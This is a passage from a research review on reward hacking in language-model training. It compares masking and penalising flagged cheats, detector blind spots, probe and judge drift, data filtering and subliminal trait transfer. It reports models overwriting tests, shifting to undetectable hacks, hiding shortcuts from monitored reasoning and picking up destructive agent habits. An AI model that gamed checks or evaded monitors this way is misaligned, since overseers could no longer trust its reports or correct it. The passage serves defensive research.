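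Smaller batches are a less likely cause. In the over-masked run described earlier, missed violations dominated the few rollouts that remained, but perfect labels leave no missed violations. The mask also removes few rollouts until cheating is common. At a violation rate of 1%, that is two or three of the 256 rollouts in a batch, far too few to destabilise training. Once a breakout is under way, the batch shrinks more, which may speed up the later stages.

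The remaining explanation is redistribution, in which a masked cheat gains probability because wrong answers lose it. This may have contributed to the rise in full cheats, but it doesn't explain the change among the unmasked rollouts. When two responses earn the same reward and share no parameters, training favours the more common one. Honest solutions and correct answers with overwritten tests both earn 3.5, and the honest solutions were at least two hundred times more common at the start. Redistribution alone should therefore have left overwriting rare among the correct answers. In the plotted run, most unmasked rollouts came to overwrite the tests, which is what we would expect if training was reinforcing a shared habit.

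The KL term can't be responsible either, because it weakly discourages cheating.

### Perfect labels in supervised training

A supervised experiment found a similar spread from acceptable answers to unacceptable ones. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) describes giving GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems that each came with one incorrect test case. To pass every test, the model had to write a special case into its solution. When a system prompt encouraged this, 28% of the answers contained a special case. The experimenters filtered out those answers with a judge model, checked the rest by hand, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining answers without the encouraging prompt.

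On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model special-cased its solutions significantly more often than the baseline. The final answers in the training data were all honest, but half of the reasoning traces before them mentioned test cases, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. One trace included a possible workaround for the incorrect expectations, followed by a decision to implement the correct logic first.

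A competing explanation is *subliminal learning*, in which a model's output passes on traits only to closely related models. To test this, the experimenters trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. In every model, removing the encouraging prompt led to more cheating than keeping the prompts matched, although the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini. Subliminal learning may therefore contribute to the effect, but it can't fully explain it.

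In this experiment, neighbouring behaviour did no harm when the prompt was the same during generation and training. Filtering out the special cases then made cheating less common, as the gradient for supervised fine-tuning on a model's own surviving samples predicts. Cheating increased only when the data contained more talk of tests than the model would normally have produced for the training prompt. In reinforcement learning, the reward for correct answers with overwritten tests can create such an excess even without a change of prompt. The evidence for the supervised effect comes from one coding task and a multiple-choice variant of it.

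How far cheating spreads to new kinds of exploit may depend on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, fine-tuned models on 13 kinds and tested them on the other 13. Without being asked to cheat, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of the new problems, while Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5%. In reinforcement learning on the same problems, Qwen 3 models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

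The loophole in Wong and colleagues' experiments may therefore be unusually easy to learn. A single trick works on every problem, and the prompt names the function to replace. Moving from attempted to full cheats also takes little generalisation, since both can contain the same fake function. EleutherAI's results suggest that a Qwen model would be slower to carry a habit over to a different kind of exploit. They also suggest that, under masking with a narrow label, habits might spread this way more in GPT-OSS, but nobody has tested this.

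### A broader label and what it costs

The labels were perfect in that they always matched the researchers' definition of cheating, which depended on whether the code was correct. If two rollouts contained the same fake run_tests() but only one solved the problem, the mask would remove the one that didn't solve it, and training would reward the other. The choice of rule also changes the measured violation rate, which for models trained without an intervention was about 79% if the rule forbids unearned rewards and about 93% if it forbids tampering with the tests.

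A mask applies only to rollouts with the labelled outcome. The tendency behind that outcome can survive in other rollouts, and in this case it earned a reward there. A trainer who wants to mask a behaviour therefore has to check which other rollouts show the same tendency and how well they score. Failed cheats are less of a concern than successful cheats that happen to contain correct work.

In this task, a broader label would be easy to write, since a program can check whether an answer defines run_tests(). At the starting rate of 0.09%, it would mask only about one rollout every four steps. Losing the correct answers among those rollouts would matter little, because the model solves the same problems far more often without touching the tests. Such a label should stop training from directly reinforcing overwriting, but it would not penalise overwriting, and some other behaviour that the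 label narrowly misses might spread instead.

Developers rarely have a label this exact outside an experiment. The researchers could identify full cheats only because they had run the real tests, and a developer who can do that can use the results as the reward and close the loophole. Wu and Tang say that, for their own task, restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than intervening in training. The perfect label is mainly useful for showing how well masking can work at best.

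For realistic detectors, Wong and colleagues recommend lowering the threshold so that the mask removes many attempts as well as cheats. The narrow definition counts each flagged attempt as a false positive, so a high false-positive rate is partly intended. In their medical chat task, a lower threshold combined with easier questions cut the rate of agreement with patients' wrong diagnoses by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and reduced accuracy by only 1.2 points. Removing any one of the changes made the result worse, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from catching attempts and how much from catching more cheats.

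The mask also removed a large part of the training data. At the chosen threshold, the probe flagged 75% of the violations in a separate test set, but also 48% of the acceptable answers. If a mask removed half of a group of sixteen answers at random, a prompt that the model solves 20% of the time would have no correct answer left in 17% of groups, compared with 3% without the mask. Those groups would usually contribute nothing to learning the task.

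Losing correct answers can also make cheating more likely. Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, in effect masking the rest, and lowered the limit in stages from 50 to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner their models began to cheat successfully. They did not mask the cheats in those runs, so the effect may be weaker when a detector catches most of them. Easier problems can have the opposite effect. Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to overwriting the tests, although Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still did. Wong and colleagues likewise found that cheating took hold in only 60% of their unmonitored runs on an easier problem set. A trainer who masks more rollouts may therefore need to add problems that the model can solve, so that enough honest successes remain in each batch.

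## Masking with a detector that makes mistakes

Cheating still took over in four of ten masked runs with perfect labels. Real detectors also miss violations, and a missed violation keeps its full reward whether the trainer masks or penalises the ones the detector catches. The harm depends largely on whether the misses follow a pattern.

### Random and systematic misses

A detector's misses are random if every violation has the same chance of escaping detection, and systematic if that chance depends on what the rollout contains. The rate of random misses stays constant during training, but systematic misses can become more common because the model can learn to produce more of the violations that the detector tends to miss.

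Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the effects of random and systematic errors in verifiers, the programs that decide whether an answer is correct. A verifier that accepts a wrong answer affects training much as a missed violation does, because a bad rollout keeps a good reward. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers and introduced errors into a perfect verifier. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. When the verifier systematically accepted certain wrong answers, training stalled at a lower accuracy or collapsed.

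A verifier's error rate before training was a poor guide to the outcome. One faulty verifier accepted any answer within a set distance of the right one, above or below. When Egashira and colleagues made it accept wrong answers on only one side of the right one, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models were worse.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reaches a similar conclusion but also finds limits to how much random error a model can tolerate. One Qwen model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when rewards were flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without the flips. A Llama model collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions.

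### Catching three forms of cheating out of four

Suppose a model can cheat on a coding task in four ways and uses each in 1% of its rollouts. In the other 96% it attempts the problem honestly and passes a quarter of the time. A pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and every cheat passes. A detector with systematic misses always catches three of the four kinds of cheat and never catches the fourth. A detector with random misses catches each cheat with 75% probability. At the start the two detectors perform equally well, because both catch 75% of cheats on average and neither flags honest work.

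The table gives the average advantage of a cheat before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A masked cheat counts as zero in this average, and masking happens before the baseline is computed.

| Treatment of flagged cheats | Systematic misses: the three caught forms | Systematic misses: the missed form | Random misses: every form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward as scored | +0.72 | +0.72 | +0.72 |
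| Mask | 0 | +0.74 | +0.19 |
| Penalty of 1 | −0.25 | +0.75 | 0 |
| Penalty of 2 | −1.22 | +0.78 | −0.72 |

If the misses are random, a large enough penalty makes cheating unprofitable. Let $\rho$ be the share of cheats that the detector catches, $f$ the share of honest attempts it wrongly flags, $c$ the penalty and $s$ the honest success rate. A cheat then earns $1-\rho c$ on average and an honest attempt earns $s - fc$, so honest work pays better when

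$$c\,(\rho - f) > 1 - s$$

The difference $\rho - f$ is called Youden's index, and Gupta and Joshi likewise use it to measure how much of the learning signal survives a verifier's random errors. A mask has no such threshold. It makes cheats count less often, but each cheat the detector misses still earns the full reward.

If the misses are systematic, no penalty reaches the fourth form. Both treatments slightly raise its advantage, because they remove rewards from competing rollouts and so lower the average reward.

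We can estimate how long cheating takes to become as common as honest work by assuming natural policy gradient and treating an honest attempt and each form of cheating as single choices. When the detector's misses are random, cheating takes 3.4 times as long to catch up under the mask as it does without a detector, and a penalty of 2 prevents it from taking over. When the misses are systematic, the fourth form of cheating catches up by itself in 1.4 times as long as cheating takes without a detector, whether training uses a mask or a penalty of any size. Nearly all rollouts eventually cheat in this case, but the detector flags only about 3% of them under the mask and almost none under a penalty of 2.

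The calculation assumes that discouraging three forms has no effect on the fourth. In a neural network, all four forms share weights, so penalizing three might also discourage the one the detector misses.

### Six toy tasks with a blind spot

Ward and colleagues built six simple training environments in which the detector recognises some forms of a hack but never others. They trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, with three seeds per environment. The hack earns extra reward on half the prompts and is impossible on the rest.

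In object_qa, the model answers questions about household objects. A correct answer earns 1.0. On questions about colour, each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" adds 0.1, up to a total of 0.3. The detector flags "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but not "indeed". For example, "A banana is actually yellow" and "A banana is indeed yellow" both earn 1.1, but the detector flags only the first.

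Without an intervention, the model often used both "indeed" and "actually". With a penalty for flagged answers, it consistently wrote "indeed". The penalty was not too small, since it was 10, a hundred times the reward for one extra word.

| Environment | Task | Rewarded hack | Initial hack rate | Initial rate of undetectable hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| object_qa | Answer questions about objects | Add words such as "indeed" | 8.0% | 6.4% |
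| cities_qa | Name or check a city's country | Add words such as "indeed" | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| addition | Add two three-digit numbers | Add words such as "indeed" | 14.7% | 2.8% |
| persona_qa | Answer questions in a given tone | Add flattering words | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| repeat_extra | Repeat a phrase once | Repeat it several times | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| sort | Sort a list of numbers | Copy the list unsorted | 4.7% | 3.3% |

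The researchers compared penalties with filtering, their term for dropping flagged rollouts, which amounts to masking. With both methods, detectable hacks nearly disappeared, but the models still hacked at high rates, almost always in undetectable ways.

Detectable hacks nearly disappeared even though a mask doesn't push them down. Apart from addition, where they made up about 12% of answers, they were rare to begin with, at 2.2% or less, so for the most part the mask only had to keep them from becoming more common.

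Ward and colleagues chose tasks and detectors for which penalties fail, so these environments show what can happen but aren't evidence of how often it does. They say they did not measure how common such failures are in practice. Their detectors are also simple rules, with much more clearly defined blind spots than a judging model has.

In an appendix they added random misses to the systematic ones, so that the detector caught only 50%, 25% or 10% of the detectable hacks, and fixed the penalty at 2.0. In object_qa, an answer with three of the rewarded words gains 0.3, and at 10% recall its expected penalty is 0.2. The net gain of 0.1 equals what the undetectable word "indeed" earns alone, so the penalty no longer gives the model a reason to prefer "indeed". At 25% recall the expected penalty is 0.5, so the model still has a reason to prefer it. The appendix tests only penalties and the paper's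 own method, which routes flagged rollouts to removable parameters. That method led to less hacking at every recall level. The effect of these random misses on masking remains untested.

They saw the same replacement in a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code. The detector detected one of three kinds of hack. Penalising that kind eliminated it, but another rose from 1.6% of rollouts to about 26%, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who picked the best conventionally trained model by reward and flagged hacks would have chosen one that hacked on 28% of rollouts. This experiment had no masked runs either.

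### Masks and penalties at equal accuracy

The first round of experiments on the LeetCode task provides the most direct comparison. The researchers imitated imperfect detectors by randomly flipping some of the perfect labels. They also tried a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a probe trained on examples of the loophole.

Masking did less damage to learning than penalties did, but it suppressed cheating less well. At the same detector accuracy, masked models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalised ones (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). But cheating rose above 20% in four masked runs and only one penalised run. With the judge, whose accuracy in training was only about 50%, two of the three masked runs ended in cheating, while the penalty still gave some protection.

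The difference in learning probably comes from false alarms. When a detector wrongly flags a legitimate solution, masking removes it from training, while a penalty makes the model less likely to produce anything in it, including the good code.

The penalised run that failed used labels with 90% accuracy and a penalty of 3.0. A cheating rollout received a reward of 0.5 if caught and 3.5 if missed, for an average of 0.8. An honest failure received 0.5, so training still reinforced cheating on problems the model couldn't solve. A penalty of 4.0 would have lowered the average for cheating to −0.1, but would also have punished wrongly flagged honest rollouts more heavily.

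In the second round, Wong and colleagues used detectors built with less information about the loophole. They trained a probe on examples of deception from unrelated settings. On a sample of coding answers, it caught 51% of the cheats and wrongly flagged about 10% of the other answers. A Qwen3 235B judge, prompted with a general description of reward hacking, caught 67%, with 3.5% false alarms. When they penalised whatever these detectors flagged, most runs still ended in cheating.

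Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well or better, even compared with probes and judges that had scored higher before training. Their errors were random, so the model had no pattern to learn. The inequality above helps explain why 90% was often enough. If the penalty equals the reward for correctness, honest work earns a higher average reward once the model solves more than 20% of the problems, which is about the rate at which Qwen3-4B started. By the time cheating usually emerged, the model solved about 35%, and Wong and colleagues calculate an average reward at that point of about 1.25 for an honest attempt and 0.8 for a cheat.

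### What happens to the detector

Training can change how a model represents its own cheating, and a probe that reads those representations may then stop working. To measure this, Wong and colleagues ran the same responses through the model before and after training and compared the probe's scores. Training with the simple probe penalty lowered the average score by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found no such drift in the masked runs.

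Masked runs could still end in cheating, because the probe missed some kinds of cheating from the start and the model came to cheat in those ways. Masking therefore kept the probe from getting worse but didn't improve it.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the drift. In an online discussion of the work, another researcher reported a drop of 0.17 in models trained on the hackable task without a probe, and argued that learning from cheating rollouts is enough to change how a model represents cheating. If so, a mask would still help, because it excludes the rollouts that the probe catches when computing the policy gradient.

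With a judge, masking brought no benefit over a penalty. The main advantage of masking a probe's flags is that it avoids drift in the representations the probe relies on, but a judge reads only the text. Judges can still become less accurate during training. In three penalised runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A new judge would therefore have missed much of the same cheating in the finished model.

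A better judge helped. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had almost the same accuracy before training, at about 85%, but models penalised by GLM 5.1 cheated less and solved more of the test problems (19.4%, compared with 12.7% for those penalised by Qwen3 235B). Wong and colleagues say they would need to test more judges to be confident of this pattern.

### The medical and biography tasks

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other tasks, lowering the detectors' thresholds and training on easier prompts. They compared masking the rollouts that a probe flagged with penalising those that a judge flagged. Because the detectors differ, the results don't isolate the effect of masking rather than penalising.

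In the medical chat task, the judge's penalty and the masked probe both reduced agreement with patients' wrong diagnoses to the level of models trained without the loophole. The penalty cut the rate by 23.2 percentage points without reducing accuracy, and the probe cut it by 22.4 points.

Their results differed on the biography task, in which the model writes a paragraph about a famous person and earns reward for accuracy, quality and the number of facts, which counts double. Without an intervention, the model learned to invent details, even though well-supported ones would have earned more reward. The share of its claims supported by the reference text fell from 23% to 11%.

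| Biography task | Supported claims | Detail score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23% | 0.30 |
| No intervention | 11% | 0.96 |
| Masked probe, improved design | 11% | 0.88 |
| Penalty from judge, improved design | 32% | 0.40 |

The judge's penalty reduced the share of biographies that counted as hacked by 86.2 percentage points, while masking with the probe reduced it by 9. Using the probe for a penalty instead of a mask would have worked slightly better, but the larger problem was how many hallucinations the probe missed. It caught 68% of those in its test data, but only about 30% of those that emerged as the hacking spread. Masking leaves the other 70% or so in training with their full reward.

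### Choosing between them

The main argument for a penalty is that it actively discourages cheating. In the coding task, runs in which the penalty made up a larger part of the reward were less likely to end in cheating, and small or infrequent penalties failed to stop it. Penalties can also greatly reduce cheating when the judge is imperfect. Wu and Tang penalised rollouts that Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged as hacks, which cut cheating from 99.9% to 31.6% in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 23.6% in Llama-3.2-3B. Those rates are still high, and the penalised Phi-4-mini solved only 8.1% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% when it trained without the loophole.

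Strong penalties can also destroy the model's ability to do the task. Wong and colleagues tried a penalty proportional to the probe's score, up to twice the reward for correctness. Four of ten runs collapsed to giving only wrong answers. This penalty takes some reward from nearly every rollout, so a wrong answer with a low probe score can end up above the group average, and training then reinforces it. Collapse was rare across the whole project, affecting 12 of 670 runs.

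Even when a penalty appears to work, it can make the detector worse at catching cheating. In one run with a low threshold, the model never started cheating, but the probe flagged so many honest answers that training still lowered the probe's scores. In a test afterwards, the probe caught 48% of known cheats, down from 89%. If that model had started to cheat later, the probe would have been much less likely to detect it.

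*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The case for masking is strongest when the detector is a probe that developers want to keep using after training, or when false alarms are common and the task is hard to learn. Wong and colleagues recommend masking for probes, though it suppresses the behaviour less than a penalty does and shrinks the effective batch. They found no advantage in masking with judges, so a penalty from a capable judge looks like the better choice, as long as it doesn't dominate the reward.

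Neither method deals with violations the detector never flags, and more training data of the same kind won't reveal them. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during training is generally not enough to identify the wrong answers a verifier accepts, or to guarantee fewer of them without losing correct ones. Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent ones.

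An occasional check by something more reliable, such as a human audit or a more expensive test, does help. Moya and colleagues use partial audits to correct the reward, which reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers in their experiments. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier on every tenth step was enough to rescue most of the stalled runs, but the collapsing runs needed it on every second step.

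## Filtering violations out of supervised training data

In reinforcement learning, a detector has to check hundreds of new rollouts at every step, and the model can shift towards violations the detector misses. A supervised dataset doesn't change during training, so a developer can check every example once before training, even by a slow or expensive method. In one experiment, removing the cheats from such a dataset kept cheating near zero throughout a later reinforcement learning run. In other experiments, models learned the unwanted behaviour from examples that no longer contained it.

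### Removing the seed before reinforcement learning

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which an exact check for cheating takes almost no compute. The model gets a few numbers and a target, as in the game Countdown, and must combine the numbers into an expression that equals the target. It answers by editing two files. One holds the problem, with a blank for the expression, and the other holds the test. The model can cheat by rewriting the test so that it always passes, or by changing the numbers or the target. The training reward depends on whether the test passes and on the answer's format. The researchers separately compute a *true reward*, which is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem.

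The training examples came from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. When it couldn't find a solution, it sometimes cheated without being told to, for instance by making the test return True. From about 16,000 answers, the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. This common way of filtering synthetic data removes failures but keeps successful cheats. About 1.2% of the remaining examples, or roughly 190, were cheats.

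After fine-tuning on this data, models still cheated close to 0% of the time. The researchers then trained them with GRPO on new problems, and the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90% during training and above 96% in the final evaluation. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers also removed every cheat from the examples before fine-tuning and then repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any treatment they tried. That run did not mask or penalise cheating, and a successful cheat would still have earned the full reward.

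### Why a few examples matter so much

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model samples. These runs used eight rollouts per prompt. If seven fail without cheating and one cheats, the cheat has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure has −0.38, leaving aside the formatting reward. Training therefore strongly reinforces even a single cheat on a hard problem.

The way the fine-tuned model cheated also suggests that it learned to cheat from the examples. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always cheated by rewriting the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat in reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning, never altered the test and instead changed the target to a number it could reach.

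*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes similar amplification on science tasks that a judge scores against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. One model was first trained on teacher responses written to satisfy the rubric. During reinforcement learning, its responses increasingly included claims to meet the requirements without the required content. By step 600, a search for phrases typical of such claims flagged 75.2% of its responses. The figure was 1.7% for a model that had started from on-policy distillation, in which a teacher guides the student on the student's own output. When the judge regraded the flagged responses without crediting these claims, the first model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

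A filter that misses some cheats may only delay the problem. Under natural policy gradient, if cheating always earns the same amount more reward than honest work, its odds grow by the same factor at every step. Cutting the starting rate from 1% to 0.01% therefore only doubles the time until half the rollouts contain cheating, because the rate takes about as long to rise from 0.01% to 1% as from 1% to 50%. To prevent cheating altogether, the filter has to make it so rare that the model doesn't sample it before training ends.

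Khalifa and colleagues trained three 3-billion-parameter models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time in every case, and having fewer cheats in the data only slowed the rise. With 5% cheats, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, compared with 45% to 52% at the higher levels. Replacing three quarters of the cheats with honest examples, which takes the data from 20% cheats to 5%, therefore lowered the final cheating rate in the two Qwen models but not in Llama.

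Even a perfect filter can't remove a tendency that doesn't come from the filtered data. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat without seeing any examples of it. The filtering experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the six that didn't. It therefore shows that a filter can stop fine-tuning from introducing cheating, but not that clean examples would have protected the two models that learned to cheat on their own. Qwen3-4B also found the LeetCode loophole without any examples of it.

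### Filtering compared with penalties and prompts

The researchers tried several alternatives on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning it on the contaminated examples. Two added a warning to the prompt. *Inoculation prompting* instead tells the model during training that it can override the test, then removes that instruction after training. This is meant to make the model associate cheating with the instruction, so that it stops cheating when the instruction is gone.

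| Intervention | Cheating | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Remove cheats before fine-tuning | Near zero throughout | About 0.78 |
| Penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 | Below 20%, lowest with the largest penalty | Recovered and kept improving |
| Mild warning in the prompt | Below 20% | Settled near 0.4 |
| Strict warning in the prompt | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Near 100% with the instruction, almost none without it | Fell early, then partly recovered |

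The penalties were milder than those in the LeetCode experiments. A successful cheat earned 1 minus the penalty, so even with the largest penalty, 0.75, it earned 0.25, while an honest failure earned nothing. Cheating earned less on average than trying honestly only if the model's honest success rate was above 0.25 with the largest penalty, or above 0.75 with the smallest. This may be why larger penalties worked better. On problems the model couldn't solve honestly, cheating still earned more under all three penalties.

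The penalties also reduced cheating on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models programming problems from HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, showing them up to three of the tests and hiding the rest. A judge model looked for answers that copied expected results from the visible tests or returned constants chosen to pass them. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained without a penalty, 38% of its passing answers on HumanEval were cheats, compared with 15% when it was trained with the largest penalty. On LeetCodeDataset, the rate fell from 14% to 3%. But the rate on HumanEval was only 3% before this training, so the penalised model still cheated about five times as often as the original. The researchers do not report this test for the filtered model, so it is unclear whether filtering would have done better.

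Filtering requires an exact check of every example, but only once, while a penalty requires a detector throughout training. In this task, comparing the files is enough to detect cheating, because every cheat alters one of them. The researchers recommend filtering where a one-time check is feasible and a penalty where it isn't.

### Honest answers to a dishonest prompt

Since o4-mini cheated rarely and without encouragement, most of its honest answers probably had little to do with cheating. The honest answers in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* had more to do with it, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them under a prompt that encouraged cheating. As described above, fine-tuning on those answers with the prompt removed still made cheating more common.

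Cheats left in the training data are unlikely to explain the effect. The experimenters sampled ten answers per problem to find honest ones and ended up with only 146 examples. They also searched by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge model had missed. The effect also appeared in the multiple-choice version, where the model picks one of two programs and no judge is needed to spot a cheat.

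The $\nabla \log p$ result doesn't apply here, because the model wrote the examples under a different prompt. Write $s$ for the encouraging prompt, $\pi_0$ for the original model and $V$ for the set of cheats. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid s,q)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) \,\middle|\, o \notin V\right]$$

A model that fitted the filtered data perfectly would reproduce the encouraged model's honest answers in their original proportions and never cheat on the training prompts. The increase in cheating must therefore come from what a model learns from the 146 examples long before it fits them perfectly.

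One commenter on the study suggested that training may change the model's reasoning more than how it finishes, because its reasoning was less settled before training. If the model then tends to act in line with its reasoning, more reasoning about passing tests would lead to more cheating, even though every training example ended honestly. This would fit the results for other models trained on the same data. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before training, cheated less. For them, the honest endings may have been the more unusual part of the examples. Another commenter predicted that much longer training would push cheating below its original rate, as the formula implies for the training prompts, but the experimenters report no such test.

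Selection could also contribute. If the filter mostly leaves problems on which cheating is unnatural, answers to them may come little closer to cheating than talking about passing tests. Sampling ten answers per problem weakens this explanation but doesn't eliminate it. A problem on which the model cheats 90% of the time has a 65% chance of producing at least one honest answer, so the filter would remove about a third of such problems.

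The study's most striking comparison is harder to interpret. Training on honest answers without the encouraging prompt led to nearly as much cheating as training only on cheats with the prompt. A commenter objected that the second model may have just learned to obey the prompt, which would make it a poor baseline for how much a model learns from cheats. Fine-tuning on the final code without the reasoning would be a more informative test. The experimenters agreed that this would be valuable but hadn't done it, so they can't say whether the honest code itself contributed to the cheating.

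### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning, the other possible explanation for the perfect-labels result, is a more extreme case that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A teacher model receives a system prompt such as "You love cats" and continues lists of random numbers. The experimenters discard any output that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. They fine-tune a student on the rest, without the system prompt, and ask it about its favourite animal. The student sometimes names the teacher's favourite, although nothing in its training data mentions animals.

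How well this works depends heavily on how the student trains. The open-weight experiments mostly use *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. The correction's *rank* limits how complicated it can be. Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights, and concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA. Transfer also depended on the prompt. When they tested a preference for wolves at rank 32, the student gave the target answer 50.4% of the time if training and evaluation used the same system prompt. That fell to 12.9% if the evaluation left the system prompt out, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

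*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) traced the peak to using one learning rate for all ranks. Low ranks need a higher rate, and when Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 correction named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also obtained transfer without LoRA, using a teacher biased by a change to its internal activations rather than by a prompt.

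The correction matters for filtering because developers use the methods that strengthened transfer to keep fine-tuning from changing a model too much. Feng and colleagues found that penalties on the size of the weight changes had the same effect as a low rank. They argue that a hidden preference is a simple change to the model, so training is more likely to produce it when complicated changes are penalized. A filtered dataset that is harmless under one training setup can therefore be harmful under another.

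The effect isn't limited to number lists. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in all eight new tasks it tested, and describes a method that prevented transfer without reducing task performance. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used biased teachers to paraphrase ordinary text and removed paraphrases that changed the meaning. Students still acquired the teachers' preference. The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. A stricter content filter wouldn't have helped, because the content didn't carry the preference.

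A shared base model matters much more. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen teacher trained to count letters passed part of that skill to a Qwen student through answers to unrelated instructions, raising the student's accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control that learned from an ordinary Qwen model. Feng and colleagues did find weak transfer between different base models.

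Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether a tendency to cheat could pass from one model to another through training data. They changed a Qwen model's internal activations so that it hacked a chess environment in which it could beat a chess engine only by tampering with the game. They then trained copies of the original model on 100,000 number sequences from the altered model. The copies tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for controls. But the copies learned from the altered model's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens at each position. These contain more information than the numbers themselves, and someone who fine-tunes on filtered text doesn't have them. In another of their experiments, on a hidden trigger that makes the model answer in French, training on sampled text took 50 times as many examples as training on probabilities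 and produced a weaker effect.

Some researchers have tried to filter out the hidden signal. According to *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), the most effective approach in most cases targets *divergence tokens*, the places where teachers with different biases would have written something different. Nief and colleagues cite an earlier finding that masking these tokens eliminates the effect. But to find them, a developer needs versions of the teacher with other biases, and so has to know roughly what to look for. Methods that estimate each example's influence on the student removed much of the effect by acting on only 10% of the examples, but not consistently.

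### Discarding whole trajectories from a biased agent

The experiments above show that filtered text can carry a preference or a skill. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tests whether the same happens with an agent's actions. Its filter resembles rollout masking because it discards a whole trajectory if any part breaks the rule.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks where the right action was to delete something. They used this model as a teacher to produce 400 trajectories on tasks that gave no reason to delete anything, such as writing a report. They then filtered out every trajectory that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove", "purge" or "wipe". They trained a student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining trajectories and tested it on 100 ambiguous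 tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

Part of that increase came from the teacher's planning style rather than its bias toward deletion. The teacher wrote short plans that went straight to one action, and a student that copies this style has less chance to investigate first. To measure this effect, the researchers trained a control teacher on the same 150 tasks, with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. The control's student chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. In a longer version of the test, where the agent could look things up before acting, the rates were 24.9% for the biased teacher's student, 4.9% for the control's student and 3.2% for the original model. Most of the effect was therefore specific to the teacher's bias.

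The three runs behind the 35.5% average varied widely, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. When the researchers added a language model to audit the filtered data, it removed one trajectory out of 1,200, and the average rose to 41.8%, which mostly reflects this variation between runs. On tasks that explicitly forbade destruction, students acted destructively in 0% to 3% of trials in nearly every condition.

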